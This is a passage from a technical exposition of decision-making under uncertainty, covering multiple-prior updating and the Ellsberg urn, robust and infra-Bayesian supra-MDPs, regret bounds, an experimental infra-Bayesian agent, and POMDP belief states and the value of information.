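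Suppose the agent now learns that the ball is not yellow and updates every distribution in its set by Bayes' rule. The table gives the probability of winning for three possible urns.

| Black and yellow balls | Plan: black | Plan: red | After "not yellow": black | After "not yellow": red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 black, 60 yellow | 2/3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 30 black, 30 yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
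| 60 black, 0 yellow | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Lowest over all urns | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

Red now guarantees 1/3 and black guarantees nothing, so the agent bets on red. It has seen and remembered everything the plan depended on, and nothing unexpected has happened.

The plan to bet on black was safe because black and yellow share sixty balls. With fewer black balls there are more yellow ones, so whatever the agent loses on black it gains on yellow. Once the agent updates its distributions on "not yellow", gains on yellow can no longer offset losses on black. In backward induction, switching from black to red raises the guaranteed value after "not yellow" from 0 to 1/3, but lowers the guaranteed value of the whole plan from 2/3 to 1/3.

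An agent sure of one urn would prefer black whenever that urn held more than thirty black balls, both before and after the announcement, so no single row of the table produces a reversal. The reversal occurs because the worst urn for a bet on black differs from the worst urn for a bet on red, and the announcement changes how much each matters.

Tossing a coin after "not yellow" guarantees 1/2 at that point, which is more than betting on either colour guarantees. But evaluated from the start, tossing the coin still guarantees only 1/2, since there may be no yellow balls, whereas the original plan guarantees 2/3.

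The agent would be better off without the announcement, because it would then choose "black or yellow" over "red or yellow" and keep its guarantee of 2/3. If it foresees its switch to red, it should be willing to give up as much as 1/3 to avoid hearing the announcement. With a single distribution and perfect recall, free information never has negative value.

### Letting nature choose afresh

Backward induction works again if the set of distributions is rectangular, a condition that the economists Epstein and Schneider (2003) introduced in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*. One can combine distributions in the set by using one distribution's probabilities for the first step and then, after each possible outcome, the probabilities of any distribution in the set, chosen separately for each outcome. The set is rectangular if it contains every such combination, and the same holds at every later step.

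The condition is equivalent to letting nature, LaValle's imaginary second player, choose any of the available distributions at each state and action, regardless of its earlier choices. Its choice after one outcome then doesn't limit its choice after another, so the worst case for a whole plan consists of the worst cases for its parts.

The credal environments defined earlier satisfy this condition automatically, because they assign a separate set to every run and action. The urn, by contrast, is a set of complete stochastic environments, one for each composition, and nature must choose one before the draw and keep to it.

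Iyengar (2005), in *Robust Dynamic Programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, applied the idea to MDPs. In a robust MDP, the agent observes the state but knows only a set of possible transition probabilities, and it looks for the policy with the best worst case. If nature chooses afresh from the set κ(x, a) at each state x and action a, the optimal values satisfy the robust Bellman equation:

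V(x) = max over a of [min over p in κ(x, a) of Σ p(x′) · (r(x, a, x′) + γV(x′))]

The equation differs from the ordinary one only in taking a minimum. Taking the minimum can't widen the gap between two guesses of V, so the update is still a contraction for a discount factor below 1. With finitely many states and actions, some memoryless deterministic policy is therefore still optimal.

The usual objection to rectangularity is that it adds distributions that the modeller knows to be impossible, which makes the agent too cautious. In the urn example, the probability of yellow lies between 0 and 2/3, and the probability of red after "not yellow" lies between 1/3 and 1. Rectangularity allows every combination of these values, including 0 for yellow and then 1 for red, as if all ninety balls were red. The overall probability of red, which the agent knows to be exactly 1/3, can then be anything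 from 1/9 to 1.

With this larger set, planning to bet on black guarantees nothing and planning to bet on red guarantees 1/3, so the agent bets on red from the start and never changes its mind. It is consistent, but it has given up a bet it could have known had a 2/3 chance of winning.

Enlarging the set to make it rectangular does not always make the agent more cautious. For the unmanaged tigers, the highest extinction probability in the range, 0.2, is the worst one in every year, so a policy's worst case is the same whether the unknown probability is constant or can vary. The agent becomes more cautious only when the worst distribution differs from point to point and the original set doesn't allow that combination.

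Modelling a constant unknown as a fresh choice at every step can also prevent the agent from learning about it. Suppose an agent must predict the tosses of a biased coin. If nature picks the bias once, the agent can count heads and tails and soon predict almost as well as if it had known the bias. If nature can pick a new bias before each toss, the earlier tosses contain no information about the next one, and no method of prediction guarantees better than chance. Where conditions do change, as the connectivity of the tigers' habitat does, a fresh choice at each step may be the accurate description.

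### Supra-MDPs

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed by Kosoy and Alexander Appel, uses the same kind of set for agents that cannot model their environment exactly, for instance because it contains other agents as complex as they are. A hypothesis in this theory describes some properties of the environment and leaves the rest open. One form it can take is a crisp supra-MDP, which consists of:

- a set of states S with an initial state s₀, and a set of actions A;
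- a transition rule T that assigns a credal set of distributions over next states to each state and action;
- a loss function L(s, a) and a discount factor γ.

The model differs from an MDP only in its transition rule, which gives a set of probability distributions over next states instead of just one. "Supra" refers to the supremum, because the agent minimises its highest expected loss. "Crisp" means that the sets contain ordinary probability distributions, without the extra number that the theory's update rule will require.

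Credal sets in this theory are closed and convex. Convexity means that every mixture of two distributions in a set is also in the set. Adding these mixtures doesn't change the worst case for a given policy, because the expected loss under a mixture is a weighted average of the two distributions' expected losses and can't exceed the larger one.

For a finite horizon, an optimal policy follows from the last step backwards:

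1. At the last step, choose the action with the smallest loss in each state. Call that loss C(s, N).
2. At an earlier step n, find the worst distribution in T(s, a) for each state and action, which is the one with the highest expected value of C(s′, n + 1).
3. Choose the action with the smallest sum of immediate loss and worst expected future loss. That sum is C(s, n).

The resulting policy is Markov, meaning it depends only on the state and the step. The calculation is efficient if one can quickly find the worst distribution in each set. This is easy when the set has finitely many corners, because the expected loss is highest at one of them. For the tigers, one only has to check the two corners, 0.08 and 0.2.

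Suppose each year without tigers costs 1 and each year of management costs 0.15. With management, the probability of extinction is 0.06. The table gives the worst expected total cost if the tigers are still alive, assuming the conservation group acts optimally in later years.

| Years left | Manage this year | Do nothing this year | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0 | Do nothing |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.20 | Do nothing |
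| 3 | 0.458 | 0.560 | Manage |
| 4 | 0.761 | 0.966 | Manage |

With four years to go, the group should manage the tigers for two years and then stop. Management is worth more early because an early extinction causes more years of loss. If the group knew that the probability of extinction without management was 0.08, it would do nothing for all four years.

For an infinite horizon with discounting and finitely many states and actions, Appel and Kosoy proved that some optimal policy depends only on the current state. The proof starts from any optimal policy and switches, at some step, to whichever policy is optimal for the state reached. The switch can't increase the expected loss, and repeating it leads to a memoryless policy. The proof depends on splitting the worst-case expectation over a whole run into a worst case for the first n steps and a worst case for what follows each possible outcome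 of those steps. This split is possible because nature chooses afresh.

A supra-MDP is also a zero-sum game between the agent and nature. Both see the state, the agent picks an action, and nature picks a distribution from T(s, a). Results about such games therefore apply directly to supra-MDPs.

### Merging states

A credal set can also replace details that a modeller doesn't want to track. Suppose the full model of the tigers is an ordinary MDP with three states: well connected, poorly connected and extinct. Without management, the probability of extinction is 0.08 in the first state and 0.2 in the second. Merging the two living states gives the supra-MDP above, in which the credal set contains extinction probabilities from 0.08 to 0.2.

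In general, a function c maps the original states to a smaller set. The credal set for a merged state and an action consists of the transition distributions of all the original states in that merged state, with the probabilities of next states that c merges added together, and all mixtures of these distributions. The mixtures are necessary because a record of merged states may leave several original states possible, and the actual probability of the next merged state is then an average over those states.

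Merging states usually destroys the Markov property, as it did for the agent that couldn't distinguish two halls on its way to the printer. Here the credal set covers every way the hidden detail could affect the next step, so the model can remain state-dependent. If the losses are the same within each merged state, any bound on a policy's loss in the supra-MDP also holds in the full MDP. The four-year plan for the tigers has an expected loss of at most 0.761, however their connectivity changes.

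This is useful when the full state space is too large for a learning algorithm, or when nobody knows its detailed dynamics. The drawback is that the agent has to prepare for bad conditions even when conditions are good. A group that could see and predict connectivity might skip management in the well-connected years.

### Causal laws and hidden states

A copolicy is a complete rule for nature's choices in a supra-MDP. It takes the history and the agent's latest action a and returns a distribution from the set T(s, a), where s is the current state. Fixing a copolicy turns the supra-MDP into a hypothesis about what the agent will experience. If the agent observes the states, every copolicy is an ordinary stochastic environment, and the supra-MDP represents the set of all these environments.

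A policy produces one distribution over infinite runs with each environment in the set. The function that takes a policy to the closed convex set generated by these distributions is a crisp causal law:

Λ : policies → credal sets of distributions over runs

In infra-Bayesianism, causal laws play the role that single environments play in ordinary learning theory. Given a causal law Λ, the agent judges a policy π by its highest expected loss over the distributions in Λ(π).

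Some laws can't be represented by any supra-MDP with observed states. Suppose the tigers' probability of extinction is unknown but the same every year. A supra-MDP on the two states "extant" and "extinct" would let nature choose 0.08 this year and 0.2 the next, which the law excludes. To represent this law, the probability must be an unobserved part of the state.

A crisp supra-POMDP allows such hidden states. It has a credal set of distributions over the initial state, a transition rule of the same kind as before, and a function that gives the agent's percept in each state. Random sensor errors need no separate treatment, since the modeller can include the sensor reading in the state.

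The crisp causal laws are exactly those that come from supra-POMDPs. In a supra-POMDP built for a given law, each hidden state consists of the record so far and an environment compatible with the law. Nature selects the environment at the start, with no restriction on the probabilities it uses. After that, the environment responds to the agent with ordinary probabilities, and each percept reveals only the latest entry in the record. This construction puts all the uncertainty that lacks probabilities into the initial state.

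The urn has this form, with its composition as the hidden state. An agent that could see the composition would bet on whichever color, red or black, had more balls, and would have no reason to change its plan after hearing "not yellow". The announcement reveals the outcome of the draw but not nature's earlier choice, which still affects what happens next.

Hidden states also rule out the simple form of the backward calculation, as they do in an ordinary POMDP. Nature's copolicy may depend on these states, which the agent never sees. But if the current state, the action and the next percept always determine the next state, an agent that knows the initial state can track the state from there, and the results for observed states still apply.

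### An update that keeps the plan

The agent at the urn doesn't need the enlarged set if it updates differently. The most common procedure for sets is to apply Bayes' rule to every distribution separately, but this discards how well each distribution predicted the observation. For example, "not yellow" was certain if the urn held sixty black balls, but had a probability of 1/3 if it held none. The procedure also discards how much the agent stood to win under each distribution if the observation had been different.

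The infra-Bayesian rule keeps both. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write each member of the set as a pair (λμ, b), called an affine measure. Here μ is a probability distribution over runs, λ is a scale factor and b is a fixed amount of utility. The value of a policy with utility f is the lowest value of λE[f] + b over the set, where E is the expectation under μ. At the start, an ordinary distribution has λ = 1 and b = 0. After an observation, the agent updates every pair as follows:

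1. Keep the probabilities of the runs that fit the observation, without scaling them up to a total of 1.
2. Calculate the expected utility from all the runs that the observation rules out, and add it to b.
3. Shift and rescale all the pairs together, so that a utility of 0 everywhere has the value 0 and a utility of 1 everywhere has the value 1.

The last step doesn't affect which action is best, because it changes the values of all actions in the same way.

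For the urn, let k be the probability of black, between 0 and 2/3. After "not yellow", the pair for k contains a weight of 1/3 on red, a weight of k on black, and b = 2/3 − k, the expected winnings from yellow. The lowest value for red is 1/3 and the lowest for black is 0, without rescaling, if we leave out b. With b, the two bets have these values:

- Black: k + (2/3 − k) = 2/3 for every k.
- Red: 1/3 + (2/3 − k) = 1 − k, which is 1/3 in the worst case.

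The agent bets on black, as it planned to, and the values are the same as before the announcement. In this example the pairs need no shifting or rescaling.

If the set contains only one distribution, b adds the same amount to the value of every action and doesn't affect the choice, so the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating. With several distributions, b can differ between them and change which one is worst. The updated set is then usually no longer crisp, because its members have different totals and offsets.

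The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler had already described an equivalent rule in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (1993). Infra-Bayesianism combines it with reinforcement learning theory, in which an agent learns about its environment over many steps.

A drawback of the rule is that it depends on the agent's utility and on events that didn't happen. If yellow had paid nothing, b would be 0 for every k and the agent would bet on red after the same announcement. Two agents with the same prior information, evidence and available bets can therefore choose differently because of what each would have won on yellow. To calculate b in a longer problem, an agent must also know what it would have done after other observations.

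It is reasonable to ask why an agent should still care about yellow when it knows that the ball isn't yellow. One reason is that a designer who chooses a policy at the start wants the agent to carry it out. Another is that guarantees about learning apply to the whole policy. These are reasons to prefer consistency, but they don't show that the agent's initial set should govern its later choices. Someone who thinks that only the remaining possibilities should count can accept the reversal, or use a rectangular set and bet on red from the beginning.

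### Priors over sets and regret

An infra-Bayesian agent may assign ordinary prior probabilities to several hypotheses, each of which is itself a set. It averages over the hypotheses and takes the worst case within each one. For instance, it might give probability 0.9 to the law with a constant extinction rate and 0.1 to the law in which the rate can vary.

After an observation, the agent multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the amount still at stake under it. This amount is the guaranteed value if everything from then on goes as well as possible, minus the guaranteed value if everything goes as badly as possible, with the agent's usual utility for runs that the observation has ruled out. If the hypothesis is a single distribution, this amount is the probability of the observation. A hypothesis under which the agent's actions can't make a difference has no effect on its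 choice of policy, so the agent doesn't give up because one hypothesis is hopeless.

The regret of a policy under a law is its worst-case expected loss minus the lowest worst-case expected loss that any policy could achieve under that law. Infra-Bayesian regret is the average of this regret over the prior. The true environment does not have to be one of the hypotheses. If it satisfies a law that the agent learns to exploit, the agent does at least about as well as the best guarantee for that law.

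For supra-MDPs that return to the initial state after every H steps, Tian and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, give an efficient algorithm whose regret over E episodes grows at most as E^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. Appel and Kosoy improved the rate to √E in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*. Ignoring factors that depend on H and the numbers of states and actions, the average regret per episode after a million episodes would be on the order of 0.01 under the first bound and 0.001 under the second. It is an open problem whether an efficient algorithm can achieve the √E rate with factors polynomial in these quantities.

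### A first implementation

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept reinforcement learning agent of this kind. Its belief is a finite set of affine measures. The agent stores only the corner points that can determine a worst case. The update maps straight lines to straight lines, so it never creates new corners. At each step, the agent calculates the worst-case value of every policy on a finite list, samples an action from the best policy and updates its belief.

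They first compared the infra-Bayesian agent with a Bayesian agent on four bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two arms with unknown reward probabilities. When the infra-Bayesian agent's set contained a single measure with the same prior, the two agents behaved identically, as the theory predicts.

In another bandit problem, an unknown mechanism could reset the probabilities before every step, within the range 0.3 to 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 to 0.8 for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. Its regret per step can't exceed 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, while the regret of an agent that always chooses arm 1 can reach 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. But Aryal and colleagues gave the classical agents priors concentrated on single corners of the permitted range, and they acknowledge that a uniform prior would also have led those agents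 to choose arm 2. The experiment shows that a Bayesian agent's choice depends on its prior, which the ranges alone do not determine, but not that a sensible Bayesian would do worse.

Another experiment used a version of Newcomb's problem with a reward of 1 in the transparent box and either 10 or 0 in the opaque one. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the opaque box has an expected reward of 10α and taking both has 11 − 10α, so taking only the opaque box is better when α is above 0.55. The agent chose correctly both above and below this value. However, its model already contained the rewards, the predictor's accuracy and how the prediction depends on the policy. Any agent that compared the expected rewards of whole policies would have made the same choices, so worst-case reasoning made no difference here.

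The general theory can represent a perfect predictor without letting the environment depend directly on the policy. It includes one environment for each prediction and assigns an infinite reward if the agent proves the prediction wrong. Taking one box then yields 10 if the prediction was "one box" and infinity otherwise, for a worst case of 10. Taking both yields 1 if the prediction was "both" and infinity otherwise, for a worst case of 1, so the agent takes one box. This works only if a wrongly predicted agent has some chance of reaching the choice that would prove the prediction wrong.

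In the most informative experiment, one arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the better-paying arm is a trap, because it also has a small chance of a reward of −1,000. The Bayesian agent has a prior probability that the world is risky, whereas the infra-Bayesian agent treats "safe" and "risky" as possibilities without probabilities. Both assign ordinary probabilities to which arm pays better. The table shows the results for agents that always choose the action with the highest current value.

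| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 0.040 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 0.99 on risky | 9.6 | 0.040 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 0.01 on risky | 609.6 | 0.650 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0.000 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 0.01 on risky | 0.4 | 0.015 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with the right prior. Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, and acts on it, hardly helped the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior. Its median regret with Thompson sampling was still 595.2.

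In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was about a hundred times that of the Bayesian agent. Each pull of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 to regret, so a regret of 39.6 means 99 such pulls. The figures for risky worlds imply that a run had about 100 pulls, so the agent pulled the worse arm almost every time. Its caution is worthwhile if catastrophes are likely or the prior is unreliable, but the experiment can't show how often either is the case.

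The agent handles only stateless problems with finitely many outcomes and few hypotheses. Its actions never change the situation it faces next, so these experiments do not test the backward calculation for supra-MDPs, the merging of states, or planning with hidden states. Aryal and colleagues leave multi-step decision problems to future work and note that their agent's regret still grows linearly with time.

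## Hidden outcomes and belief states

An agent that can't see the state of its environment can work out how probable each state is. These probabilities make up its belief state. The agent always knows its own belief state, so it can use backward induction on belief states even when backward induction fails for the hidden states.

### The belief update

A POMDP has the states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards of an MDP. It also has a set of percepts, a probability Pr(o | a, x′) of receiving the percept o when action a has led to state x′, and an initial belief that gives the probability of each starting state. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes a robot that has a map of a large office building but sometimes overshoots and mistakes corridors for corners. The robot might be almost certain that it is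 in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. A separate probability for each place can express this belief, whereas a single best guess with a margin of error can't.

LaValle's chapter *Sensors and Information Spaces* lists three sources of information about a hidden state: the initial conditions, the percepts and the actions already taken. An agent with belief b that takes action a and receives percept o combines them as follows:

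1. For each state x′, calculate the probability that the action has led there, which is Σ μ(x′ | x, a) · b(x), summed over all states x.
2. Multiply this by Pr(o | a, x′), the probability of the percept in that state.
3. Divide by the total of these products over all states, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. The total is the overall probability of the percept, Pr(o | b, a).

The result is Bayes' rule with the prediction from the first step as the prior:

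b′(x′) = Pr(o | a, x′) · Σ μ(x′ | x, a) · b(x) / Pr(o | b, a)

In an example from Kaelbling and colleagues, four cells lie in a row from west to east. The third is the goal, and the other three look alike. The agent is equally likely to start in any of those three. When it tries to move east, it goes east with probability 0.9 and west otherwise. If a wall blocks the way, it stays where it is. The table shows the agent's belief if it tries to move east twice without seeing the goal.

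| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 (goal) | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| After one move | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |
| After two moves | 0.100 | 0.164 | 0 | 0.736 |

The two percepts are the same, but the agent learns from each. After the first move, cells 2 and 4 are equally likely. From cell 2, the second move would probably have reached the goal, so not seeing the goal makes cell 4 much more likely.

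The agent can discard its record once it has updated its belief. The update depends only on the old belief, the action and the percept, so two records that lead to the same belief also lead to the same probabilities for everything that follows. The most probable state alone would not be enough, because the best action can depend on how probable that state is. If the key is in the left drawer with probability 0.51, the agent should decline and take 0.6, but at 0.99 it should open the drawer.

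As an exception, Hauskrecht (2011) mentions in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that probabilities for the current state don't contain everything the agent needs if percepts or actions take effect only after a delay. The modeller can then add the pending percepts and actions to the state.

### Beliefs as observed states

Because the agent can calculate its belief from its record, beliefs satisfy the condition for observed outcomes. The only thing the agent can't predict is the next percept. If it takes action a, its belief changes from b to the updated belief b′ with the probability of the percept that produces b′. A POMDP is therefore an MDP whose states are beliefs, and it has its own Bellman equation:

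V(b) = max over a of [Σ b(x) · r(x, a) + γ Σ Pr(o | b, a) · V(b′)]

The first sum is over the hidden states and the second is over the percepts. An optimal policy needs only the current belief and, if the horizon is finite, the number of remaining steps.

Kaelbling and colleagues note that the first sum might seem to reward the agent merely for believing that it is in a good state. They answer that the agent calculates its beliefs from a correct model, so a state to which it gives probability 0.8 is the actual state in 80% of such cases. The sum is therefore the true expected reward. An agent with a wrong model could overestimate its expected reward.

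### What a look is worth

Suppose the drawers have wooden fronts, and the key is equally likely to be in either one. Opening a drawer is worth 0.5, so the agent should decline and take 0.6. Now suppose it can first look once through a cloudy pane, which indicates the correct drawer with probability 0.8. If the look indicates the left drawer, the probability of "left" rises to

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

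The agent should open the indicated drawer, so a look with no penalty raises its expected utility from 0.6 to 0.8. Looking through a clear pane with a penalty of 0.1 gives 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and an agent that sees the key without a penalty gets 1.

The value of a look depends on what the agent already believes. The table gives the best expected utility for several initial probabilities of "left". In the fourth column, the agent takes the clear look.

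| Probability of "left" | No look | Free cloudy look | Clear look for 0.1 | Key visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.832 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 1 |

In the last row, the cloudy look is worthless because the agent would open the left drawer whatever it saw. The clear look could change the agent's choice, but would do so too rarely to justify its cost.

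The agent can use these values to plan several looks by backward induction. Suppose it starts at 0.5 and may take up to two cloudy looks. After the first, one drawer has a probability of 0.8. A second look then raises the expected utility from 0.8 to 0.832 (third row), because the agent can decline if the two looks disagree. If each look lowers utility by 0.02, the agent should look twice, for a net expected utility of 0.792. If each lowers it by 0.05, the agent should look once, for a net of 0.75. If looks are unlimited and don't lower utility, there is no optimal policy.

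### The price of planning with beliefs

An agent can hold infinitely many beliefs about even this cabinet, where the key has only two possible positions, so it can't list a value for each belief. For a finite horizon, the problem is still solvable because the values have a simple shape. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a plan as a policy tree, which specifies a first action, then a second action for each possible percept, and so on. A tree's value at a belief is the average of its values in the hidden states, weighted by their probabilities, so with two states its graph is a straight line. The best value at any belief is the height of the highest line there.

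After one cloudy look, the agent has three possible actions for each of two percepts, so there are nine trees. If b is the probability of the state "left" before the look, the tree that opens the indicated drawer is worth 0.8 for every b. Always opening the left drawer is worth b. Opening it if the look indicates "left" and otherwise declining is worth 0.48 + 0.44b. The second and third trees have counterparts for the right drawer, and the other four trees are never best. As b rises from 0.5, the agent should open the indicated drawer until b reaches about 0.73. From there until about 0.86, it should open the left drawer if the look indicates "left" and otherwise decline. Above that, it should always open the left drawer.

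The number of trees grows extremely fast with the number of steps. With three actions and two percepts, there are 3 trees for one step, 27 for two, 2,187 for three and more than 14 million for four. An algorithm can discard trees that are never best, but Hauskrecht notes that identifying the useful ones is computationally intractable. For an infinite horizon, finitely many straight pieces may not describe the optimal values exactly, though they can approximate them as closely as one likes.

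Planning with beliefs also requires a complete and correct model. Suppose the agent thinks the cloudy look is right with probability 0.8, but it is right only half the time. The agent will open the indicated drawer and get 0.5 on average, when declining would have given it 0.6. Sinha and Mahajan point out that an agent can't calculate its belief while it is still learning the environment's law. Even with a known law, the update may take too much computation for the small processors in many robots.

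### Why seeing the state cannot hurt

The agent's best value in the cabinet never falls when it observes more for free. This holds generally for agents that maximise expected utility under a single probability distribution. Compare two agents in the same environment, one that sees only percepts and one that sees the states. Suppose that utility depends on the states and actions, and that the environment responds only to actions. The second agent can imitate any policy π of the first:

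1. Whenever action a leads to state x′, it draws an artificial percept o with probability Pr(o | a, x′).
2. It takes the action that π prescribes for its record of artificial percepts and actions.

Every run of states and actions then has the same probability as it would for the first agent, so the expected utility is the same. The optimal value for the agent that sees the states is therefore at least as high as the other's. The same proof works for two imperfect sensors if an agent can imitate one by adding noise to the other. For instance, an agent with a clear pane can imitate one with a cloudy pane by falsifying a fifth of its observations at random.

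The agent at the urn preferred not to hear the announcement, but only because it would not have kept to its plan afterwards.

The inequality is also useful for computation. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) describes two upper bounds on the value of a belief. The first solves the problem as if the agent could see the state and averages the resulting values over the belief. The second, called QMDP, assumes that the agent chooses its next action without seeing the state but sees the state at every later step. QMDP is the tighter bound because it uses a single next action for all the possible states, whereas the first bound can use the best action for each state.

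For the wooden cabinet with equally likely drawers and no looks, the first bound is 1. QMDP gives 0.6, which is correct because the agent makes only one choice.

### Acting to learn

QMDP chooses actions badly when the agent has to look for information. Suppose a clear look reduces the agent's reward by 0.1, while waiting reduces it by 0.05 and reveals nothing. Under the QMDP assumption, the agent will see the key after either action, so it values waiting at 0.95 and looking at 0.9, and it waits. Its belief is still 0.5 afterwards, so it keeps waiting and never opens a drawer. The correct policy is to look immediately and then open the drawer with the key, for a total reward of 0.9.

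If an agent sees every state and knows the environment's law, the value of an action depends only on its reward and the probabilities of the next states. Two actions that differ only in the percepts they produce therefore have the same value, and the agent never gains by giving up reward to observe more. When states are hidden, percepts affect the agent's belief and therefore its later choices.

A POMDP needs no separate category of information-gathering actions. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that, in general, every action changes both the world and what the agent knows. A robot that stops to ask for directions arrives later, and a robot that drives into a wall learns that it was in a dead end. Hauskrecht gives the example of a doctor who can order tests, start treatment or wait. Tests may reveal the disease, but it can get worse in the meantime, and the wrong treatment can rule out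 the right one later.

An agent that sees every state may still experiment if it doesn't know the environment's law. In that case, the law itself is hidden.

### Belief sets

Without probabilities, the agent's belief state is the set of states it considers possible. LaValle's *Nondeterministic Information Spaces* describes a two-step update. First, the agent collects every state that its action could have led to from any state in the old set. Then it keeps only those compatible with the new percept.

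In LaValle's example, the states are 0, 1 and 2. The next state is the current state plus the agent's action plus a disturbance of 0 or 1, with the count returning to 0 after 2. The sensor shows the state plus an error of 0, 1 or 2. Suppose the agent knows that the state is 0 or 2 and takes action 1. From 0 it could reach 1 or 2, and from 2 it could reach 0 or 1, so all three states are now possible. If the sensor shows 3, the agent can exclude state 0, because the error is at most 2, and its new belief set is {1, 2}. A reading of 4 would have left only state 2.

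An environment with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty belief sets, which is 7 for three states and more than a million for twenty. This number is finite, whereas even two states allow infinitely many probability distributions. LaValle notes that a planner can treat belief sets like ordinary states. An agent that must be certain of reaching a goal should continue until every state in its belief set is a goal state.

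### When a coin or a clock helps

If two states look the same, an agent without memory has to treat them the same way. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) gives an example with three states and two actions. The first two states produce the same percept, and the third is the goal. To reach it, the agent has to take one action in the first state and the other in the second. A deterministic memoryless policy takes the same action in both, so it never reaches the goal. A policy that picks each action with probability 1/2 reaches the goal with probability 1. If a wrong action leaves the state unchanged, this takes four steps on average. An agent that knows where it starts and can remember its first action needs only two.

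Randomising helps the memoryless agent because it sometimes produces the right sequence by chance. An agent with perfect recall can follow that sequence deliberately. More generally, it could make all its random draws before the first move, one for every record it might encounter, which amounts to choosing a deterministic policy at random. By the same averaging argument as before, at least one of these deterministic policies does at least as well as the randomising policy. Sinha and Mahajan attribute the equivalence between randomising at each step and drawing a whole policy in advance to Kuhn's theorem, a game theory result that assumes perfect recall.

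The argument fails for a memoryless agent because the lottery contains policies the agent can't follow. Two tosses can select different actions in two states that look alike, but a deterministic memoryless policy has to take the same action in both.

A clock can also replace some of the missing memory. In an example from Sinha and Mahajan, the agent walks along an endless row of cells. One action is correct in cells 1, 2, 4, 7, 11 and so on, and the other is correct everywhere else. A correct action earns 1 and moves the agent forward, while a wrong one loses 1 and returns it to the first cell. At each step the agent perceives one of two colours. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best deterministic memoryless policy earns about 4.0 in total, because it makes a mistake at every third step. Simulations suggest that randomising hardly improves this. An agent that knows the time can calculate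 which cell it is in and always act correctly without looking at the colours, so it earns 10 in total.

Randomising can still improve the worst case of an agent with perfect recall if nature can't see the coin, as it did for LaValle's robot. Suppose nature puts the key in one of the wooden drawers, and declining is worth only 0.4. Without randomising, the agent can't guarantee more than 0.4, but if it tosses a fair coin to choose a drawer, it finds the key with probability 1/2 wherever nature has put it. The lottery argument doesn't apply because the worst position of the key depends on how the coin lands, and nature has to choose one position for both outcomes of the toss. If declining is worth the original 0.6, it remains the better choice.

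### Agents that cannot keep a full belief

Many practical agents use a simpler summary than a belief, which Sinha and Mahajan call an agent state. The agent updates it from the previous summary, its last action and the new percept, without using the environment's law. One example is a list of the last few percepts and actions, which reinforcement learning researchers call frame stacking. An agent that remembers only its last two percepts would know where the key is just after hearing it click, but would forget soon afterwards.

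If such a summary can't predict the expected reward and the next summary as well as the whole record can, the agent lacks perfect recall, and each step is like a decision by a different member of a team whose members share a goal but not information. The Bellman equation for the summaries can then give a poor policy, because the best action now depends on what the agent will have forgotten later.

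Sinha and Mahajan describe how to find the best policy of this kind from the designer's position. The designer must choose a rule for every step before the agent starts, without seeing any percepts. For each choice of rules, the designer can calculate the joint probabilities of the environment's state and the agent's summary at each step. Backward induction over these joint probabilities gives the best sequence of rules.

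Sinha and Mahajan also show that the designer never needs a randomising rule if the rules may vary over time, because the best deterministic rule at each step is at least as good as any randomising one. But randomising can help if the agent has to use the same rule at every step. In one of their examples, with three states and no informative percepts, the best fixed rule is to choose one of the two actions with a probability of about 0.39.

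The designer's method requires a known law and may take a lot of computation, since it plans over joint distributions of states and summaries. A method that takes less computation is to treat an imperfect summary as an observed state and measure its errors in predicting rewards and later summaries. Sinha and Mahajan call a summary an approximate information state if these errors are bounded. If the errors are small, the resulting policy performs almost as well as one that uses the whole record.

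### When only the start is unknown

In some problems, the agent is uncertain only about the initial state, and nothing random happens afterwards. Bonet (2009) studies such problems in *Deterministic POMDPs Revisited*. The current state and action determine both the next state and the percept. One example is Mastermind, where a player guesses a secret word and learns how many letters match. Another is finding a counterfeit coin with a balance. If one of twelve coins is too heavy or too light, there are 24 possible initial states. Each weighing has three possible results, so two weighings can distinguish at most nine states, and the agent needs at least three weighings.

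The number of states the agent considers possible cannot grow, because each initial state leads to exactly one current state. It shrinks only when a percept rules out some states or when an action, such as a tilt that always sends the key to the left, leads from several states to the same one.

This also limits the number of beliefs. For each initial state, the agent needs to know only what the current state would be if it had started there, or that its percepts have ruled out that start. With n states, there are at most (n + 1)ⁿ combinations of these entries, a bound that Bonet credits to Michael Littman. The bound is about 26 billion for ten states, but the number of beliefs is finite even when they are probability distributions.

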